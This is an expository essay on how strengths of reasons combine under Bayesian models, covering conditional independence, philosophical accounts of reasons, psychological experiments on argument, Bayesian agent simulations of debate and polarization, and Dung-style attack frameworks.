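Conditionally independent reports can still be correlated. If two witnesses are each right nine times in ten and the claim is as likely to be true as false, the chance that the second will assert it is 0.5 at first and 0.82 after the first has asserted it. The reports are correlated because both witnesses tend to tell the truth. Addition goes wrong only if something else links the reports, such as a conversation between the witnesses beforehand.

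### Three witnesses or three newspapers

In the five-reasons case, one can read the weights as natural-log ratios and start from a probability of one half for P. A weight of 2.0 then means that the evidence is about 7.4 times as likely if P is true as if it is false. If all five reasons are conditionally independent, the total is 6.5 − 3.5 = 3.0. The odds of P are *e*³, or about 20, and its probability is about 0.95. (On Pollock's base-10 scale, the same total would mean 0.999.)

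If A, B and C are the same report repeated, B and C add nothing for someone who knows A. The total is then 2.0 + 0.5 − 3.5 = −1.0, which gives P a probability of about 0.27.

Cases between independence and repetition are closer to repetition than one might expect. Suppose a newspaper that does its own reporting would carry a story with probability 0.74 if P is true and 0.10 if P is false. The story then has a strength of 2.0. One newspaper has carried it, and a second has an even chance of simply copying the first. The second will then carry the story with probability 0.87 if P is true and 0.55 if P is false, so its report adds only 0.46. Even if the chance of copying is one in ten, the second report adds 1.4 rather than 2.0.

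The result also depends on the starting probability. If the defendant starts as one of 1,000 equally likely suspects, a total of 3.0 raises the probability of guilt to only 2 per cent. Bayes' rule favours the same side as Singer and colleagues' weighted sum if the starting probability is one half and all the reasons are conditionally independent.

### Two guests who avoid each other

Two good reasons can cancel out, as in Nair's example of John and Bill, who avoid each other's parties. Let H be the claim that exactly one of them will come this week, and suppose the probabilities are as follows.

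| Who comes | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only John | 0.30 |
| Only Bill | 0.30 |
| Both | 0.05 |
| Neither | 0.35 |

Learning that John is coming raises the probability of H from 0.60 to 0.30/0.35, or about 0.86. The likelihood ratio is 4, so this reason has a strength of about 1.4, and the news about Bill has the same strength. Adding the two strengths would raise the probability of H to 0.96, but H is certainly false if both men are coming.

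The general formula gives the right answer. If exactly one of them comes, the chance that it is Bill is 0.5, but it falls to 0 if John comes. Bill's coming is therefore not independent of John's, given H. For someone who already knows that John is coming, learning that Bill is coming too is conclusive evidence *against* H, with a log-likelihood ratio of minus infinity.

Dependence can also make two reasons stronger than their sum. A report from one fallible witness leaves some doubt, but if two such witnesses never make the same mistake, their agreement proves the claim.

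Nair's earlier example about the colour of a bird's feathers may meet the condition for addition. A nature documentary and a travel guide can together outweigh a textbook if their authors worked separately, but not if the guide's author got the colour from the documentary.

### Nair's proposal for belief and action

Nair uses these results to answer two challenges about adding up reasons: what the numbers mean, and why strengths add in some cases but not in others. On the simplest version of the proposal, a fact is a reason for someone to believe a claim if it raises the probability of the claim for that person, and the log-likelihood ratio gives its strength. The numbers come from the person's degrees of belief. Bayesians argue that probabilities can represent someone's comparisons of confidence if those comparisons obey certain rules, such as that anyone more confident in A than in B, and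 in B than in C, must be more confident in A than in C. Nair's answer to the second challenge is that strengths add when the reasons are conditionally independent.

This account covers only reasons for belief. A promise to help a friend move is a reason to help, but its strength is not the amount by which it raises the probability that you *will* help. To extend the account to action, Nair uses Kearns and Star's view, from *Reasons as Evidence*, that a fact is a reason for you to do something if and only if it is evidence that you ought to do it. The promise is evidence that you ought to help, so its strength as a reason is the log-likelihood ratio for that claim.

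Kearns and Star give six arguments for this view of reasons for action. One is that a single use of "reason" can cover both belief and action, as when we say that the wet ground is a reason to believe that it is raining and to take an umbrella. Another is that people often work out what they ought to do by considering their reasons, which would be miraculous if reasons were not evidence about it. A third is that the view explains how reasons can vary in strength, outweigh each other and combine, since evidence does the same.

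Their definition of outweighing needs repair, though. Read literally, it compares how probable each piece of evidence makes the claim it supports, so the starting probability affects the result. Suppose you are 90 per cent sure that you ought to accept a job and 10 per cent sure that you ought to refuse it. One fact would raise the probability that you ought to accept to 91 per cent, while another would raise the probability that you ought to refuse to 50 per cent. Their definition implies that the first fact outweighs the second, because 91 is more than 50. But if the two facts are conditionally independent, learning both lowers the probability that you ought to accept from 90 to 53 per cent. The log-likelihood ratios, 0.12 for accepting and 2.2 for refusing, give the better comparison.

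In Nair's version, plain addition gives too low a figure for the toll bridge, the case that made addition attractive. Suppose the film and the restaurant each have an independent chance of one half of being available, and you ought to cross if and only if both are. The probability that you ought to cross is then ¼. Learning that the film is showing raises it to ½, which gives that news a strength of ln 3, or about 1.1, and news that the restaurant is open has the same strength. Adding the two strengths would give a probability of 0.75, but someone who knows both facts can be certain that they ought to cross. The two reasons are not conditionally independent, because if you ought not to cross and the film is showing, the restaurant must be closed. The general formula takes this dependence into account and gives the right verdict.

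### Taking reasons as basic

Some philosophers, including Thomas Scanlon, hold that we can't explain what a reason is in other terms, so they can't accept that reasons are really facts about confidence. Nair suggests that they can still use the same mathematics by starting from reasons and defining probability in terms of them.

Nair proposes nine axioms about the strengths of reasons, all stated without mentioning probability. One is that a tautology is neither a reason for nor a reason against a claim that it leaves open. Another is that a reason for a claim is an equally strong reason against its negation. A more complicated axiom specifies how the strengths of certain pairs of reasons must vary together. For example, if someone has rolled a fair die, learning that the number is even favours a six with a likelihood ratio of 2.5. Learning instead that the number is odd or a six favours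 a six with a ratio of 5/3. The axiom requires that if the first ratio is *x*, the second must be *x*/(*x* − 1), and 2.5/1.5 is 5/3.

Nair proves that any assignment of strengths that satisfies the axioms determines probabilities, and that the strengths are the log-likelihood ratios of these probabilities. The conditions for adding strengths then follow as before. But the axioms assume that reasons have numerical strengths, so Nair's first challenge remains open for these philosophers. Nair hopes that someone will derive the numbers from plausible rules about which reasons are better than others.

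This approach does not apply directly to reasons for action, because evidential support is symmetric, meaning that if E raises the probability of H, then H raises the probability of E. A promise to help Callie move is a reason to help her, but helping her is not a reason for having promised. Itai Sher's theory avoids this problem. Nair points out that one can also read Sher's theory in reverse, taking the weights of reasons for action as basic and deriving both probabilities and values from them.

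### Other measures of support

The log-likelihood ratio is one of several measures of how strongly evidence supports a claim. The best known is the difference between the new probability and the old one. Suppose two independent witnesses are each right nine times in ten, and the claim starts at 0.5. The first report raises its probability to 0.90 and the second to about 0.99. Each report has a log-likelihood ratio of 2.2, and both together have 4.4. The differences do not add in this way, since the difference is 0.40 for either report alone and 0.49 for both.

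Differences in probability add only if the second report would raise the probability by the same amount whether or not one had heard the first. Nair proves a similar result for the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old, but knows of no useful condition for some other measures. One measure is particularly unsuitable for debates because, according to Nair, Branden Fitelson has shown that under it, evidence for a claim and evidence against it cannot be independent in the way that addition requires.

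Whether independent reasons add up therefore depends on what "strength" measures. The log-likelihood ratio has a practical advantage for models of debate, though Nair does not claim it is the only legitimate measure. With this measure, whether strengths add depends only on how likely the evidence is if the claim is true and how likely it is if the claim is false. Two jurors who begin with different opinions about the defendant can therefore agree on how strong each piece of evidence is and whether the strengths add.

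### Where the numbers come from

A common objection, made by both Walton and Ennis, is that assigning exact numbers to premises is often impossible or unhelpful. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, reply that a probability expresses uncertainty and need not be very precise. Just as we measure a table to the nearest centimetre when millimetres don't matter, we can use only five values, from 0.1 for "very unlikely" to 0.9 for "almost certain". We can also vary the numbers to see whether the conclusion changes.

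In the five-reasons case, P would remain more probable than not even if every weight could be wrong by up to 20 per cent, because the total would lie between 1.0 and 5.0. This assumes that the reasons are independent, and repetition among them is enough to bring the total down to −1.0. How the reasons depend on each other can matter more than their exact strengths, and is often harder to find out. Without independence, a modeller who wants to cover every combination of the five reasons needs 31 likelihood ratios instead of five.

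Another difficulty is choosing the starting probabilities. Suppose an urn contains white balls and coloured balls in unknown proportions, and half the coloured balls are red and half blue. Someone who knows nothing else might give white a probability of one half, because a ball is either white or coloured, or one third, because there are three possible colours. Hahn and Oaksford respond that nobody can be equally neutral about everything, because an opinion on one question commits people to opinions on others. They add that the choice matters less as one draws more balls from the urn. But a jury has limited evidence, so its starting probabilities may still affect its conclusion.

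### Evidence that everyone already has

Nair mentions but does not discuss the problem of old evidence, a well-known difficulty for Bayesian theories. Suppose the jurors have known for weeks that the defendant's fingerprints are on the murder weapon. They are certain of it, so its probability is 1 whether he is guilty or innocent. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the fingerprints have strength 0 as a reason, although they may be the best reason to think him guilty.

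In a footnote, Kearns and Star suggest avoiding this problem by measuring the increase in probability relative to some relevant part of what a person knows, not all of it. A juror can set aside her knowledge of the fingerprints and ask how likely they would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if he were innocent.

The result now depends on what else the juror sets aside. If the juror sets aside all three newspapers that repeat one witness, each report on its own has a strength of 2.0. If the juror sets aside only one, that report has a strength of 0, whichever one it is. The three strengths add up to 6.0 in the first case and 0 in the second, but the right total is 2.0. To get it, the juror has to set aside all three reports and then bring them back one at a time, which gives 2.0, 0 and 0.

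### Doubts about reasons for action

Many philosophers doubt that evidence of what one ought to do is always a reason to do it. Suppose a newspaper reports that people in Africa are starving. The report is evidence that you ought to give money to Oxfam, but the reason to give seems to be the starvation, not the report. Kearns and Star answer that the report may itself create an obligation, since someone who ignores a reliable newspaper may be acting wrongly even if the story is mistaken. They also argue that starvation only indicates that people are badly off.

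The example is a bigger problem for defining reasons than for combining them. Once you know that people are starving, the newspaper's report is normally no further evidence of what you ought to do. The general formula then gives the report no additional strength, which avoids double counting.

Ralph Wedgwood's objection involves Buridan's ass, which stands between two identical bales of hay. The left bale is nutritious, which seems to be a reason to eat it, but nothing suggests that the ass ought to eat that bale in particular. Kearns and Star offer two incompatible replies and do not choose between them. Either the fact that the left bale is nutritious is some evidence that the ass ought to eat it, or the ass has a reason to eat one bale or the other but no reason to eat the left one in particular.

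Neither reply helps much with reasons that are certain to be outweighed. If the film and the restaurant meal are at the same time, crossing the bridge is never worth the $25 toll. Someone who knows this is already certain that they ought not to cross, so learning about the film cannot change their degree of belief. Yet the film still seems to be a reason to cross, even though it is outweighed. Kearns and Star could set aside the knowledge of the toll, as they do with old evidence, but they would then need a rule for which knowledge to set aside.

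*Reasons as Evidence and the Asymmetry Charge* (Schneider 2026) raises a newer objection about reasons for belief. Suppose Anna has strong but misleading evidence that there is no cat in her drawer. On a common view, what people ought to believe depends on the information available to them. If Anna's reasons decisively favour believing that there is no cat, then she ought to believe it. But strong *evidence* that she ought to believe something can be misleading, so it doesn't guarantee that she ought to. Reasons for belief therefore seem to differ from evidence about what one ought to believe.

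A defender could reply that the evidence, too, is about what Anna ought to believe given her present information. Schneider objects that the claim would then change whenever she learned something, so she could not update her evidence for the same claim. Schneider also argues that making the "ought" independent of anyone's information does not save the view. If the objection succeeds, it undermines the step from belief to action in Nair's proposal. The simpler account of reasons for belief would still stand, because jurors can ask how probable the defendant's guilt is, given the evidence, without asking what they ought to believe.

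### Everyday arguments

Psychologists have applied the same mathematics to ordinary arguments. Hahn and Oaksford distinguish how convinced people should be after hearing an argument from how much it should change their minds. They call the second the argument's *force*, and the likelihood ratio is one of their measures of it. "God exists, because God exists" is logically valid, but it has no force because it gives a doubter nothing new.

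*The rationality of informal argumentation* (Hahn and Oaksford, 2007) treats traditional fallacies as types of argument that can be strong or weak depending on their content. One type is the argument from ignorance, such as "ghosts exist, because nobody has proved that they don't". A similar argument, that a drug is probably safe if careful tests have found no harmful effects, can be quite good. Suppose a test detects 70 per cent of toxic drugs and correctly clears 90 per cent of harmless ones. A positive result is then 0.7/0.1 = 7 times as likely for a toxic drug as for a harmless one, and a negative result is 0.9/0.3 = 3 times as likely for a harmless drug as for a toxic one. A negative result is therefore evidence of safety, though it is weaker than the evidence of toxicity from a positive result.

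Silence can be evidence for the same reason. In *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?*, Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir (2005) imagine asking whether a colleague is coming to a picnic and hearing that he hasn't said he's *not* coming. Suppose he would have said so with probability *c* if he weren't coming, and would never say so if he were. The likelihood ratio of his silence is then 1/(1 − *c*). If nobody has replied yet, *c* is close to 0 and his silence is almost no evidence that he's coming. If *c* is 0.9, the ratio is 10.

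The strength of an argument about what to do depends on the value of the outcome as well as its probability. Hahn and Oaksford compare two objections to legalizing cannabis, that it would increase heroin use and that it would make more people listen to reggae. Even if the two predictions were equally probable, the first would be a much stronger objection.

Hahn and Oaksford also use the theory against the weakest link principle. Physicists infer that electrons exist from tracks in a cloud chamber, on the assumption that such tracks are signs of electrons. The assumption can't be more probable than the conclusion, because the tracks can't be signs of electrons if there are none. Hahn and Oaksford argue that if the conclusion could be no stronger than this assumption, seeing the tracks could never make anyone more confident that electrons exist. But by Bayes' rule it can, provided the tracks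 are more probable if electrons exist than if they don't. A defender of the principle could answer that the tracks are a direct but defeasible reason to believe in electrons, so the argument doesn't need the assumption as a premise.

Walton also describes a case in which a small man accuses a large man of assault. It is implausible that the small man would attack someone so much stronger, but also implausible that the large man would attack him in front of witnesses. Walton concludes that a claim and its negation can both be plausible, which the rules of probability don't allow. Hahn and Oaksford treat the case as evidence on both sides, which people must eventually combine into one judgement. Someone with a degree of belief of 0.6 in a claim and 0.5 in its negation would pay $6 for a bet that returns $10 if the claim is true and $5 for a bet that returns $10 if it is false, and would lose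 $1 either way.

### Tests on people

*A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance* (Oaksford and Hahn, 2004) reports one of the earliest experiments to use this approach. Participants found arguments more convincing when they were based on positive rather than negative evidence, and on 50 tests rather than one. They also took into account how firmly a character in a dialogue already believed the conclusion.

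Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir repeated the test with 73 people and new topics. In one dialogue, Brenda tells Adam that privatizing public transport is beneficial, citing either a research body or interviews with passers-by on television. Participants rated how convinced Adam should now be, from 0 to 10. Ratings averaged 5.58 when the source was reliable and 3.21 when it was unreliable. Positive arguments averaged 4.53 and negative ones 4.27. The average was 4.47 when Adam was already "fairly convinced" and 4.32 when he only "sort of" believed the claim.

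All three differences were statistically significant and in the direction Bayes' rule predicts, but only the first was large. The first is also the least surprising, since nearly any theory implies that a reliable source makes an argument more convincing.

A second experiment, with 72 people, tested arguments from silence like the one about Smith. Participants gave an average rating of 6.16 to the inference that a book is in the library because the catalogue doesn't list it as absent. The inference that it is absent because the catalogue doesn't list it as present averaged 4.0. The order was reversed for two of the other three topics, which included train timetables and hospital notes. This supports the claim that content matters, because a theory based only on the form of these arguments would give the same ranking for every topic.

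Hahn, Harris and Corner, in *Argument Content and Argument Source*, tested the Bayesian prediction that an argument's quality should matter more when its source is reliable. This is because even an excellent argument provides little evidence when it comes from someone very unreliable. A rule that added separate scores for content and source would not predict this. In two studies, people combined the two in a way closer to multiplication than addition, as predicted.

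Researchers have also tested whether Bayesian models predict the size of people's judgements, not just their direction. *Rational argument, rational inference* describes a model of inferences from statements such as "if a bird is a swan, then it is white". The model accounted for 99 per cent of the variation in one set of results.

The experiments on sources and silence don't show that people handle repeated evidence correctly, because participants judged one argument at a time and double counting arises when people combine several. Someone could judge each of the three newspapers correctly and still add 2.0 three times. Brauer, Judd and Gliner found that attitudes became more extreme when group members repeated each other's arguments, which gives some reason to suspect that people do double count.

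## Simulated agents who update by Bayes' rule

People who discuss a claim can share their conclusions or their evidence. Simulations of Bayesian agents cover both kinds of exchange. Agents who share only their conclusions easily count the same evidence twice.

### Agents who share only their conclusions

In Laputa, a model by the philosopher Erik Olsson, agents in a social network try to find out whether a single claim is true. In each step, an agent may receive evidence of its own and may talk to its neighbours. According to Assaad and colleagues' summary of the rules, an agent asserts that the claim is true if its degree of belief is above a threshold, say 0.8, and asserts that the claim is false if it is below another, say 0.2. Otherwise it stays silent. The only argument an agent hears is therefore that another agent believes or disbelieves the claim.

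The agents use Bayes' rule to revise both their beliefs and their trust in each other, because the weight an assertion deserves depends on how reliable its source is. As a result, they come to trust those who agree with them. In a simplified example, an agent believes P to degree 0.9 and thinks a speaker is equally likely to be reliable, meaning right nine times in ten, or to be guessing. When the speaker says that P is false, the agent's belief in P falls to 0.79, and its probability that the speaker is reliable falls from 0.5 to 0.26. If the agent had started with a belief of 0.1, the probability that the speaker is reliable would have risen to 0.62.

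They also treat every assertion as independent evidence. Suppose a witness tells Ann and Ben what he saw, and each of them then tells Carla that the defendant is guilty. Carla treats the two reports as independent, although both are based on the same sighting. She can't correct the mistake, because neither Ann nor Ben tells her why they think he is guilty.

### Agents who share their evidence

Assaad and colleagues designed NormAN (short for Normative Argument Exchange across Networks) so that agents pass on the evidence itself. The program starts from a *Bayesian network*, a diagram whose arrows show which variables directly influence others. Each variable has a table of its probabilities given the variables that point to it. The Asia network, a well-known medical example supplied with the program, has eight variables and needs 18 probabilities. Without the diagram, a modeller would need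 255 to cover every combination.

In the Asia network, the claim is that a patient has lung cancer. The evidence consists of whether the patient smokes, has recently visited Asia, has tuberculosis, has bronchitis, is short of breath and has an abnormal chest X-ray. A run goes as follows:

1. The program makes the claim true or false. It then makes each item of evidence true or false at random, using the item's probability given the claim.
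2. Each agent learns one or more items.
3. In each round, an agent may look for a new item and may pass one item on to all its neighbours. It speaks only if its belief has moved far enough from the claim's initial probability.
4. A neighbour who doesn't have the item yet adds it to a list and recalculates the probability of the claim given everything on the list.

The same network can produce many different debates, depending on the facts about the patient. Smoking is evidence for lung cancer, and not smoking is evidence against it.

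The modeller also chooses how agents select what to share. Under the *random* rule, they pick any item they know. Under the *recency* rule, they usually pick the one they heard last. Under the *impact* rule, they pick the item that, taken alone, most strongly supports their current side.

The list stops an agent from counting an item again when a second neighbour mentions it. The network accounts for overlap between different items. In another supplied network, called Big Net, the claim has an initial probability of 0.5, and three items are signs of an intermediate fact B, which is nine times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Separately, the signs would raise the claim's probability to 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. Their log-likelihood ratios sum to 3.2, which would mean a probability of 0.96. But the signs bear on the claim only through B, so their joint log-likelihood ratio is 2.1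 and the correct probability is 0.89. Further signs of B could never raise it above 0.9, which is the claim's probability when B is certain.

Oddly, the program does not use these connections when it generates the evidence. According to Assaad and colleagues, it draws each item separately, based only on whether the claim is true. The three signs are therefore conditionally independent, and 0.96 is the right answer. The agents have an exact copy of the network, but the network does not quite match the evidence they receive.

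Agents also need the program to label each item so that they can recognize a repeated one. A juror who hears that "someone" saw the defendant, and later that "a neighbour" did, may not know whether there was one sighting or two.

### More confident than anyone was before

Assaad and colleagues first used NormAN to study group polarization. They ran Big Net, which also contains three items that count just as strongly against the claim when true. The groups had 10, 50, 100 or 500 agents. In half the runs, every agent heard all the others, and in the rest, agents heard only their neighbours in a sparser "small-world" network. Each agent began with one item and shared items at random for 25 rounds.

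In most of the 800 runs, the group's average belief moved further in the direction it already leaned. The shift was sharper in large groups and weaker in small-world networks, where items spread more slowly. The Asia network gave similar results.

For example, three agents who each know one of the signs of B begin with degrees of belief in B of 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66. After exchanging their evidence, all three are at 0.89, which is higher than any of them started. Averaging their opinions would have put them at 0.74, and going by the strongest argument would have put them at 0.82. This shift can happen without biased processing or a preference for like-minded company.

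It does need evidence that lies mostly on one side. Assaad and colleagues explain that one should expect this even in a symmetrical network like Big Net, because strong evidence for a true claim is more likely to turn up than equally strong evidence against it. It may also have helped that agents in these runs spoke only if their belief was below 0.25 or above 0.75. Given the network's probabilities, an agent with a single item of evidence meets this condition only if that item is the strongest for or against the claim, so the most convinced agents opened every discussion.

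### Sharing only the best evidence

The second set of simulations used a network based on Agatha Christie's *Witness for the Prosecution*, in which Leonard Vole is accused of murder. It has seven items of evidence, including a maid's testimony that Vole was present, his alibi, and Romaine's statement that Vole admitted his guilt. Each of the fifty agents began with one item and an initial probability of guilt of about 0.3, and all of them heard each other. Assaad and colleagues show one illustrative run for each sharing rule.

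With random sharing, all the agents soon knew all the evidence and agreed. This took longer with the recency rule and never happened with the impact rule. Under the impact rule, agents who thought Vole guilty kept repeating the best evidence of guilt, the others kept repeating the best evidence of innocence, and nobody learned anything new. The agents' beliefs ended up scattered over the scale. Singer and colleagues' agents polarize because they forget opposing reasons, but these agents remember everything they hear.

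Every agent hears every message, so all 50 know an item as soon as one of them mentions it. Two agents can disagree at the end only if at least one of them has never mentioned the item it started with. If each agent sent one more message stating its starting item, they would all agree.

The result also depends on agents speaking in turn, with listeners updating before their own turn comes. If all agents chose their first message before hearing anyone, most or all of the seven items would probably be shared in the first round, because about seven agents hold each item and each agent speaks with probability one half. Small-world networks, in which a message reaches only a few neighbours, are a better test of the impact rule, and the scatter was greater there.

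### Three senses of "argument"

*Capturing Argument in Agent-Based Models* (Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three senses of "argument": a reason for a claim, a structure of premises and conclusion, and an exchange between people. A model can be simple or complex in each respect. Mäs and Flache's arguments, which are only +1 or −1, are near the simple end. NormAN's reasons are unanalysed propositions, but its network represents how they bear on each other. Agents that run on language models can put any reason into words, but they don't necessarily draw the right conclusions from it. Although NormAN's agents can't write text, it may therefore be the richer model of inference.

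The comparison also covers models with explicit links showing which argument attacks which. Assaad and colleagues argue that a Bayesian network can represent both kinds of defeater without such links. In the Asia network, an abnormal X-ray raises the probability of lung cancer from 5.5 to about 49 per cent. Tuberculosis would produce the same X-ray. An agent who learns that the patient has tuberculosis lowers the probability of cancer back to 5.5 per cent, because the X-ray is no longer evidence of cancer. The tuberculosis finding is an undercutting defeater, and statisticians call its effect *explaining away*.

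An agent who hears about the tuberculosis but not the X-ray stays at 5.5 per cent. A network thus avoids a problem in Singer and colleagues' model, where a juror moves towards acquittal after learning only that a witness the juror has not heard is a liar.

Assaad and colleagues' definitions are less convincing. They say that an undercutter returns a claim to its initial probability, while a rebutter pushes it below that. But suppose a reason of strength 2.0 raises a claim from 0.5 to 0.88, and an independent reason of strength 1.0 against it lowers it to 0.73. The second reason is a rebutter in Pollock's sense, since it supports the opposite conclusion, yet the claim remains well above 0.5. A better test for a rebutter is whether the new information would count against the claim by itself, as the weak opposing reason would and the tuberculosis would not.

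For the third sense of argument, an exchange between people, the paper adds agents who remember what they and each neighbour have already told one another. Six agents sat in a ring with two neighbours each. Each knew a different item from the Asia network, and they talked for 20 rounds under four rules:

| Rule | What an agent shares | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any item it knows | Everyone learns everything |
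| Random with memory | Any item not yet mentioned between the two | The same, but much faster |
| Impact | Its best item, even if already mentioned | Least exchange and largest differences in belief |
| Impact with memory | The best item that remains, given what the two have said | More exchange, but some items never spread |

Under the last rule, agents measure an item's strength by how much it adds to what the listener has already heard in that conversation. This is the right measure when items overlap. The rule doesn't produce agreement, because agents still withhold whatever counts against their own side.

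### Whose network?

A modeller who uses this approach has to supply more than a list of weights. The network about Vole needs 63 probabilities, and a 37-variable network for monitoring hospital patients needs 509. The modeller also has to decide whether the agents share a network and whether it is correct.

NormAN's agents all have the same network as the program, so two agents with the same evidence always have the same degree of belief. The model therefore guarantees that agents agree once they have shared all their evidence, and this agreement should not be read as a finding about debates.

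Real jurors may disagree about what the evidence means. Suppose the defendant's brother confirms his alibi. One juror thinks this is twice as likely if the defendant is innocent as if he is guilty. Another thinks it is twice as likely if he is guilty, because only a guilty man would need to coach his family. If both started with a 0.5 probability of guilt, the first juror is now at 0.33 and the second at 0.67. Assaad and colleagues cite work by John Cook and Stephan Lewandowsky in which Bayesian agents with different networks diverge in this way on the same evidence.

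A network can also reflect where someone drew it. In the Asia network, a recent visit to Asia makes tuberculosis more likely. The 2025 paper points out that this assumes the patient is Western, and that a patient who lives in Asia would need a different network.

### Polarization that people can see coming

Bayesian agents can end up with very different opinions if they have different evidence or different networks. Dorst argues that these differences are not enough to explain real polarization, because people can often predict which way their own opinions will move.

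A standard Bayesian can't do that. Dorst's *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian* gives the example of a coin that you think is equally likely to be fair or to have a 70 per cent chance of landing heads. Before you see it tossed once, you expect heads with probability 0.6. Heads would lower your probability that the coin is fair from 0.5 to 0.417, and tails would raise it to 0.625. The average, weighted by how likely you think each result is, equals your starting probability: 0.6 × 0.417 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.5. This equality always holds for people who update by Bayes' rule on evidence they can identify with certainty, and is known as the *martingale property*, or reflection.

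Other people can predict your opinion without violating the property. Someone who can see all three signs of B knows that the agents at 0.82, 0.74 and 0.66 will become more confident when they talk. None of the three can foresee this, since each knows only one sign. Dorst makes the same point about earlier Bayesian models of polarization, where a better-informed observer can tell how the agents will diverge but the agents can't.

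Dorst's main example is Nathan, who has no political opinions yet. He gives a probability of 0.5 to the claim that abortion is wrong and 0.5 to the claim that guns increase safety. He considers the claims unrelated, so he also gives 0.5 to their being either both true or both false. But he is about to get involved in politics, and he knows that most people who do so accept both claims or reject both. Suppose he sees at least a 40 per cent chance of becoming a Republican who is at least 70 per cent confident that both are true, and at least a 40 per cent chance of becoming a Democrat who is at least 70 per cent confident that both are false. Then he should expect his probability that the claims are either both true or both false to rise to at least 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56.

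One reply is that Nathan shouldn't treat the claims as unrelated, because if Republicans are right about abortion, they may be better judges in general and so more likely to be right about guns. With the lowest figures in the example, he would only have to start at 0.56 instead of 0.5.

Dorst answers with a more general argument about covariance, a measure of how far two claims tend to be true together:

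covariance of A and G = Pr(A and G) − Pr(A) × Pr(G)

If Nathan has the martingale property, then

present covariance = expected future covariance + covariance of his future opinions

The last term is positive because Nathan expects his opinions on abortion and guns to move in the same direction, so he must expect the covariance of the claims themselves to fall. Dorst finds this bizarre, since it seems to mean that Nathan expects to see the two claims as more opposed than he does now.

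But the covariance between two claims can fall without someone coming to see them as opposed. If Nathan found out for certain that both claims were true, their covariance would be 0, because learning either one could no longer change his confidence in the other. The general argument therefore fails to rule out the reply, and Dorst's case is strong only against people who start by treating political questions as unrelated, as plenty of people probably do.

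An example with a single claim avoids this difficulty. In 1961, the philosopher G. A. Cohen was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate study. Most students at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true by meaning alone, and synthetic ones, while most at Harvard rejected it. Once he had chosen Oxford, Cohen could predict that he would come to accept the distinction, although his choice was no evidence for it. A standard Bayesian in his position would have had to become more confident of the distinction before hearing any arguments for it.

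A reader of Dorst's essay suggested that self-selection might explain the pattern, with liberals being more likely to go to college rather than college making people liberal. Dorst cites one study in which 30.3 per cent of students became more liberal at college and 16.8 per cent became more conservative. Those students might have changed anyway, but if Nathan can foresee that he will become more liberal, he violates the martingale property whether or not college is the cause.

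Someone could also accept that people drift predictably but call the drift irrational. NormAN's agents show one way it could happen. Suppose an agent at 0.5 has a neighbour who supports the claim, knows whether the strongest sign of B is present, and mentions the sign only if it is present. Half the time the agent hears about the sign and moves to 0.82. Otherwise it hears nothing and stays at 0.5, so its average belief afterwards is 0.66. NormAN's agents never update on what their neighbours leave out, but a listener who knew how the neighbour chose what to say would treat the silence as evidence against the claim and move to 0.18, which brings the average back to 0.5. People who read only one side's newspapers and make no allowance for it would drift in the same way as NormAN's agents, and they would be mistaken to do so.

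Dorst thinks that some predictable drift is nevertheless rational, because people can't always tell what their evidence supports. Haley has seven seconds to decide whether some letters with gaps can be completed to form a word. There is an even chance that they can, and if so she finds the word half the time. If she finds it, she should be certain that there is one. On the standard view, her probability should fall to ⅓ if she doesn't, so it averages ¼ × 1 + ¾ × ⅓ = ½. Dorst holds that she should also respond to subtle hints that the letters look like a word, even though she can't be sure she has noticed any. If she has missed a word, the rational probability is then ⅔ instead of ⅓, and the average rises to about 0.58. This way of updating is never less accurate than the standard one and sometimes more accurate, yet her probability drifts upwards on average. Political arguments could work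 similarly if people find flaws more easily in their opponents' arguments than in their own, since finding a flaw gives clear evidence, while failing to find one is ambiguous.

A standard Bayesian will ask why Haley doesn't conclude that there must be a word when she notices that her probability is ⅔, since ⅔ would be rational only if there were one. Dorst answers that she can know her degree of belief and still doubt that it is the rational one.

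## Reasons about reasons: networks of support and attack

People often answer a reason by criticizing it, but a list of pros and cons cannot record which reason a criticism is about. *Measuring bi-polarization with argument graphs* (Proietti and Chiarella, 2021) gives the example of someone who has heard three arguments against COVID-19 vaccination: the world will never reach herd immunity, the virus will keep circulating in poor countries anyway, and vaccinated people can still infect others. They have also heard three in favour: vaccination is a social duty, their doctor recommends it, and they need the EU certificate.

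Two other arguments could replace the doctor and the certificate: vaccination has made other viruses disappear, and vaccinated people are less likely to infect others. The count would still be three against three, but the new arguments counter objections, so the overall case for vaccination would look stronger.

### Attack and defence

In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed representing a debate as a set of arguments plus a record of which ones attack which. A Dung framework contains no premises, no weights and no support. Müller, Vesic and Yun (2026), in *Rejecting Arguments Based on Doubt in Structured Bipolar Argumentation*, restate the main definitions:

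- A set of arguments *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument.
- A set is *admissible* if its members don't attack each other and it defends all of them.
- An admissible set is *complete* if it contains every argument it defends.

Suppose a juror argues that the defendant is guilty because he bought an unusual knife like the one that killed the victim. Another juror replies that a pawn shop sells identical knives. The argument for guilt is now defeated, because nothing attacks the reply. If a third juror points out that the pawn shop's knives have a different blade, the reply is defeated and the argument for guilt is accepted again. Researchers call this recovery *reinstatement*.

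One unanswered attacker is enough to defeat an argument here, and additional attackers make no difference. If two arguments attack each other and nothing else attacks either of them, one may accept the first, the second or neither.

### When nobody answers an attack

Betz lists, among other contested theories, the view that an argument nobody defends is untenable for everyone. Dung's definition of an admissible set incorporates this view. One difficulty is that an attack succeeds however weak it is. If someone objects to the knife evidence on the strength of a horoscope and nobody replies, the evidence is defeated.

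Loops of attacks cause another difficulty. Suppose Kim says that Lee is an unreliable witness, Lee says the same of Max, and Max says the same of Kim. All three also call Nora unreliable, and only Nora's testimony contradicts the defendant's alibi. No admissible set contains Kim's testimony, because only Lee's testimony could defend it against Max's, and Kim's testimony attacks Lee's. The same goes for the other two. The alibi therefore has no acceptable defender and cannot be accepted, even though anyone who trusts Kim, Lee or Max must distrust Nora.

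A rule called CF2 handles the loop by accepting one of the three at a time. Nora's testimony is rejected in each case, so the alibi is accepted. A defender of Dung could reply that all three may be unreliable, in which case nobody has given a good reason to doubt Nora.

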